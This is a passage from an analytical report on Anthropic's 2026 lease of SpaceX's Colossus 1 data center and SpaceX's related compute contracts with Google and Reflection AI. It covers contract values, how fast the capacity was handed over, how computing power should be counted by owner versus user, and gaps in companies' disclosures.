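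The replacements may be late. Anthropic has about $895 billion of commitments of all kinds, of which about $214 billion can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or building permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that portion after September 2027, several months after the SpaceX contracts could end. One supplier, Lambda, would lose $34.9 billion of its contract if it did not secure a building lease. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He competes with those companies, so he has an interest in spreading that claim, but if he is right, Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer.

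### An early end, or ten more gigawatts?

Two contradictory reports about the contracts' future appeared within ten days in November. On 12 November, 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026) reported that Anthropic executives had told analysts the contracts would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take back all of the computing power, but that he expected the opposite.

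The executives' reported date, the second quarter of 2027, is also the earliest the second agreement can end. They may have announced a firm intention to leave, or only explained to the analysts how long Anthropic was committed. The second possibility is plausible because the report is second-hand and does not name the executives. The analysts would also have had good reason to ask about the commitment, because Anthropic was about to go public.

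On 20 November, the Serbian news site Naslovi.net reported that, according to Musk, Anthropic had indicated it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (*Musk*, 2026). A German article, Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026), gives the same figure. No contract for this capacity is on record, and SpaceX benefits when investors believe its largest customer is staying.

Ten gigawatts is about 30 times the IT power of Colossus 1. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts in use at the end of September, and Musk hoped to add about 10 more in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Anthropic would therefore take roughly all the capacity that SpaceX hoped to add that year.

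The cost makes a quick agreement for 10 gigawatts unlikely. The June package used about 550 megawatts of IT power, by Epoch AI's figures, and cost $1.25 billion a month. At the same price per megawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost about $270 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. That revenue would have to grow about fourfold just to pay SpaceX, unless the price per megawatt fell a lot or the capacity arrived over many years.

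Both reports could still be partly true. Anthropic might end the expensive 2026 agreements in mid-2027 and sign a cheaper, longer contract for newer chips. It could then become a bigger customer of SpaceX while giving up Colossus 1, whose chips will by then be among the oldest SpaceX offers. A week later Musk said that Google wanted more capacity too, but *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) points out that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027.

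## How fast the computing power changed hands

SpaceX promised that Anthropic would be able to use Colossus 1 within weeks of signing, and SpaceX's accounts suggest it kept the promise. Before that, xAI and then SpaceX had kept the site for Grok for about 20 months.

| From | To | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk announces 100,000 GPUs, 2 September 2024 | SpaceX acquires xAI, 2 February 2026 | 518 days | Ownership |
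| Musk announces 100,000 GPUs, 2 September 2024 | Anthropic's announcement, 6 May 2026 | 611 days | Ownership, then use |
| Last recorded addition of chips, 22 July 2025 | Anthropic's announcement, 6 May 2026 | 288 days | Ownership, then use |
| Anthropic's announcement, 6 May 2026 | End of the promised month, 31 May 2026 | 25 days | Use |
| Contract signed, 3 May 2026 | End of the ramp-up at both Memphis sites, 30 June 2026 | 58 days | Use |

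The February change of ownership made little practical difference because Musk stayed in control. The same subsidiary has probably operated the building throughout. In May 2026, only the use of the chips passed to another developer.

The 20 months are therefore how long Grok had the site, and are a poor measure of how long a handover takes. The figure is also slightly too high, since the first 100,000 GPUs apparently did not run together until late September 2024. Most of the chips arrived after that or shortly before it. By Epoch AI's dates, the average chip had been available to xAI for 16 months when Anthropic announced the deal, and the GB200s for nine and a half.

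Neither company has said when negotiations began. Musk was still insulting Anthropic in public in February, so they probably took less than three months.

SpaceX's second-quarter accounts are the best evidence that Anthropic got the chips on time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion that quarter. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 19.5 percent of total revenue. Fortune (2026) puts that total at $7.8 billion, so Anthropic accounted for about $1.5 billion. Two months at the full price would have come to $2.5 billion.

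If the fee rose in proportion to the capacity, Anthropic had an average of 60 percent of its 325,000 GPUs during May and June. Colossus 1 holds about 70 percent of those GPUs. The payments therefore fit a handover that began at Colossus 1 in May and reached Colossus 2 in June, though accounting rules may also have affected when SpaceX recorded the revenue.

### Why the handover took only weeks

Colossus 1 needed no construction, because its chips, cooling and third substation were in place by February. SpaceX could charge extra for this. Sean Cray, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, said that customers pay a premium for computing power they need immediately, since a large data center can take years to build (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*).

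Anthropic also had suitable software. It already ran Claude on Nvidia chips, and its "proprietary orchestration layer" assigns each job to a suitable chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. Anthropic told investors that the layer took "years of significant investment to build", Forlini reports. A customer without such software would have needed longer to use the site's mixed chips well. The mix of chips also matters less for inference than for training.

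Using a service contract also saved time. Anthropic pays for access, while SpaceX and its affiliates keep the lease on the building, the air permit and the arrangements with the local utility. A buyer would have had to take over or replace all of these.

SpaceX could give up the whole site at once because it could train Grok at Colossus 2, which had taken much longer to arrange than the handover. xAI bought the Colossus 2 warehouse 14 months before the Anthropic deal, and the first cluster there came online about seven months after the purchase.

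Another transfer could be slower for several reasons:

- The seller may still need the chips. Without Colossus 2, SpaceX would have had to stop training Grok or wait.
- The customer may want to train one large model on all the chips. It would then need fast connections throughout, and preferably chips of one type.
- The chips may need special software. Google's TPUs, for example, do not run programs written for Nvidia's GPUs without changes.
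- The site may be unfinished, in which case the customer has to wait for power or equipment like any other.

### The contracts with Google and Reflection AI

SpaceX signed with Google on 5 June 2026, a month after signing with Anthropic. The newsletter author robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes the terms SpaceX gave investors. Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, with a reduced fee while capacity ramps up. After 31 December 2026, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Thirty-three months at the full price would total $30.4 billion.

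Google described the contract as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had also been short of capacity in May, but SpaceX gave itself almost four months to deliver Google a third as many GPUs as it had promised Anthropic within two months. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could terminate the contract if SpaceX missed a deadline of 30 September. SpaceX probably still had to install or connect some of the chips.

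The quoted terms do not specify a site. Anthropic had already taken all of Colossus 1, so Google's chips are almost certainly at Colossus 2 or a newer building. robonomics makes the same assumption and compares the price with public offers for similar chips. The cloud company CoreWeave listed GB200s at about $10.50 per GPU-hour, a little less than the $11.46 Google pays. But that was a list price without a long commitment, and a buyer of 110,000 GPUs would normally expect a discount. Google paid extra to get so many chips within months.

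Reflection AI is a much smaller customer. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the start-up to build open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 22 June it announced it would pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300 chips and other hardware at Colossus 2. It got immediate access and pays the full price from 1 July, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. After the first three months, either company can give 90 days' notice to end the agreement.

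Most reports value Reflection AI's contract with SpaceX at $6.3 billion. That is correct if the contract runs from July 2026 to the end of 2029, the end date in Quartz (2026), because it would then last 42 months at $150 million a month. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026), citing Reflection, also reports that payments run "through 2029". eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* gives an end date of May 2029, but 35 months would cost only $5.25 billion, so eWeek probably confused the date with that of Anthropic's contract.

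Reflection has not published how many GPUs its contract covers. At Google's price per chip, its $150 million a month would pay for about 18,000. robonomics estimates that the contract covers 140 to 250 megawatts, which is far too high. It seems to have divided the payments for the whole contract by annual prices per gigawatt. Dividing one year's payments, $1.8 billion, by the same prices gives 41 to 72 megawatts.

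Together, the three contracts have a headline value of about $82 billion. SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter. The lower figure is close to what the customers would have to pay if they all left as early as possible:

| Customer | Payments before the earliest exit |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May to October 2026 | about $6.5 billion |
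| Google, October 2026 to March 2027 | about $5.5 billion |
| Reflection AI, July to December 2026 | $0.9 billion |
| Total | about $12.9 billion |

Google's reduced fees up to September could account for the remaining $1.2 billion. SpaceX seems to have counted only the money its customers could not avoid paying, about a sixth of the headline value.

### Transfers that do not involve SpaceX

In July 2026, Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Reuters, reports that the deal could be worth up to $10 billion over two years. At the two prices SpaceX charges, that would pay for between 50,000 and 108,000 GPUs. As with Colossus 1, an AI developer would be renting its computers to a competitor. The companies had not reached an agreement when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote.

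Ownership can also pass to a company that doesn't develop AI. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, a company set up to borrow money bought chips from Google, which designed them, and leases them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom, which also designs chips, guarantees $29 billion. The lenders depend on Anthropic's rent, so moving the chips to another user would probably take more than 90 days.

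Anthropic's larger contracts mostly reserve capacity that suppliers have yet to build:

| Supplier | Date | Size or value | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 2026 | up to 5 GW, at least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | from mid-2026 |
| Google, cloud services | not given | at least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | not given |
| Microsoft | not given | at least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | not given |
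| Broadcom, with Google's chips | April 2026 | about 3.5 GW | 2027 to 2031 |
| TeraWulf, a data center company | by July 2026 | 401 MW on a 20-year lease | 2027 and 2028 |

The Broadcom figures come from InterCapital, an investment site. TeraWulf's Kentucky campus is the most useful comparison with Colossus 1, because it is only slightly larger. Anthropic got Colossus 1 in weeks, but it has to wait at least half a year for the first part of the Kentucky campus and could wait more than two years for the last.

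Anthropic is also arranging data centers of its own. By June 2026 it had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for over a gigawatt in total, according to Memphis Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which cites The Information. Under this programme, Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. The programme gives Anthropic more control, but the company still has to wait for the buildings.

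### Is Colossus 1 typical or exceptional?

SpaceX made three similar contracts in seven weeks, so the Anthropic deal was typical of its new business. Compared with Anthropic's deals with other suppliers, this one provided capacity unusually soon and was unusually easy for either side to leave.

Anthropic must pay the minimums to Amazon, Google and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage" (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, although it can cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if the capacity never arrives. The minimums total $276.2 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The firm part of the SpaceX contracts, $12.4 billion to $21.7 billion, is between 4 and 8 percent of that.

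SpaceX is a small part of what Anthropic has promised for the next decade but a very large part of what it pays for now. Spread evenly from November 2026, the three companies' minimums average about $3.0 billion a month, slightly less than the $3.1 billion that Anthropic will owe SpaceX alone from December. Its actual payments to the three companies will be uneven and may exceed the minimums.

Renting from a competitor is not unusual. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI products, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". Colossus 1 is different because a developer gave up an entire site that it had built to train its own models. By contrast, Google and Reflection got part of SpaceX's capacity, and the big cloud companies build data centers with outside customers in mind.

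Other developers may follow if they have chips to spare. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether SpaceX's rental business was "a one-off thing" or would become permanent. By July SpaceX was also in talks with the Pentagon, according to The Wall Street Journal. More customers would help SpaceX keep the business going, but they would not make developers more likely to have a whole data center available.

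### Who holds the computing power?

Epoch AI's directory separates owners from users. Anyone who counts Colossus 1 by owner will credit SpaceX with 276,000 H100-equivalents that work for Claude. Across both Memphis sites, the difference is larger still. The following table uses Epoch's estimates for mid-June 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents. Its last column assigns Google and Reflection their shares of the same stock, at 110,000 and 18,000 Blackwell chips:

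| Developer | By chip owner | By user, with Anthropic's contract | By user, with all three contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1.39 | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.54 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Reflection AI | 0 | 0 | about 0.05 |

A forecast of Grok's progress that assumed Grok had all of SpaceX's chips would overstate Grok's computing power by about two and a half times in the last case. The true error depends on how many chips SpaceX added before Google's arrived. Anthropic's October contracts changed the shares again, but Anthropic did not say how many chips it was getting, so nobody outside the companies can update the table properly.

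Adding up company announcements can count Colossus 1 twice. SpaceX's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of June apparently include the computers it rents out, and Anthropic also counts Colossus 1 as part of its own new capacity.

Counting computing power by user is better for estimating who can train or run models this month, but counting by owner may be better for estimating 2028, since SpaceX will still have its chips if Anthropic leaves. A count by user also depends on when the computing power changed hands, which is uncertain for Colossus 1.

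Rules that depend on computing power have to account for data centers that one company owns and another uses. If a government asked the owners of large data centers to report them, SpaceX would report Colossus 1 but might not know which models Anthropic runs there. If it asked developers which data centers they use, Anthropic would report the site, but the answer could be out of date a few months later. Asking both would work better if each company had to name the other.

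Companies often don't do so voluntarily. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They found 18 relationships, including investments as well as supply contracts:

- Both sides named the relationship in four cases, one of them SpaceX.
- Only Anthropic named it in eight.
- Only the partner named it in four.
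- Neither did in two.

Anthropic's prospectus omits a third of these relationships, and the partners' filings omit more than half. For example, the prospectus does not mention Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which Akamai disclosed.

Disclosure can also come late. Outsiders learned the later terms of the SpaceX contracts only because Anthropic was selling shares to the public.

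### Construction still sets the total

The 6 May lease created no computing power, which is the main objection to treating it as a change in the pace of AI. Fortune reports that SpaceX's own capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026. This construction added about three times the capacity of Colossus 1, and without it SpaceX could not have given up the site.

Money, buildings and electricity also limit the computing power Anthropic can get next. Some of its larger contracts still depend on suppliers finding financing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The British data center company Nscale, for example, is only required to make "best efforts" to find its financing. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers without financing might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all.

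Leasing a data center doesn't add to the total supply of computing power, but it can quickly increase how much one company has. Anthropic got the use of 325,000 GPUs in 58 days, or about 5,600 a day. xAI's 122-day build averaged 820 a day, so renting gave Anthropic new capacity almost seven times as fast as xAI had built it.

A lease can also increase the amount of useful computing without adding chips, if the tenant keeps the existing ones busier. SpaceX was reportedly not making full use of Colossus 1, while Anthropic was turning work away. Neither company has published figures for how busy the chips were before or after May, so the size of any gain is unknown.

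The rent also helps SpaceX pay for construction. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and that the company made its first operating profit since its stock offering. Anthropic apparently provided about two-thirds of that AI revenue. SpaceX can spend the money on more chips, though installing and powering them will take months.

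Anthropic took over Colossus 1 quickly only because the site already existed, and any additional capacity will have to come from other chips. Its October contracts reach full delivery in December 2026, the month by which Musk wants to finish adding 660,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. If that expansion is late, Anthropic may also have to wait.
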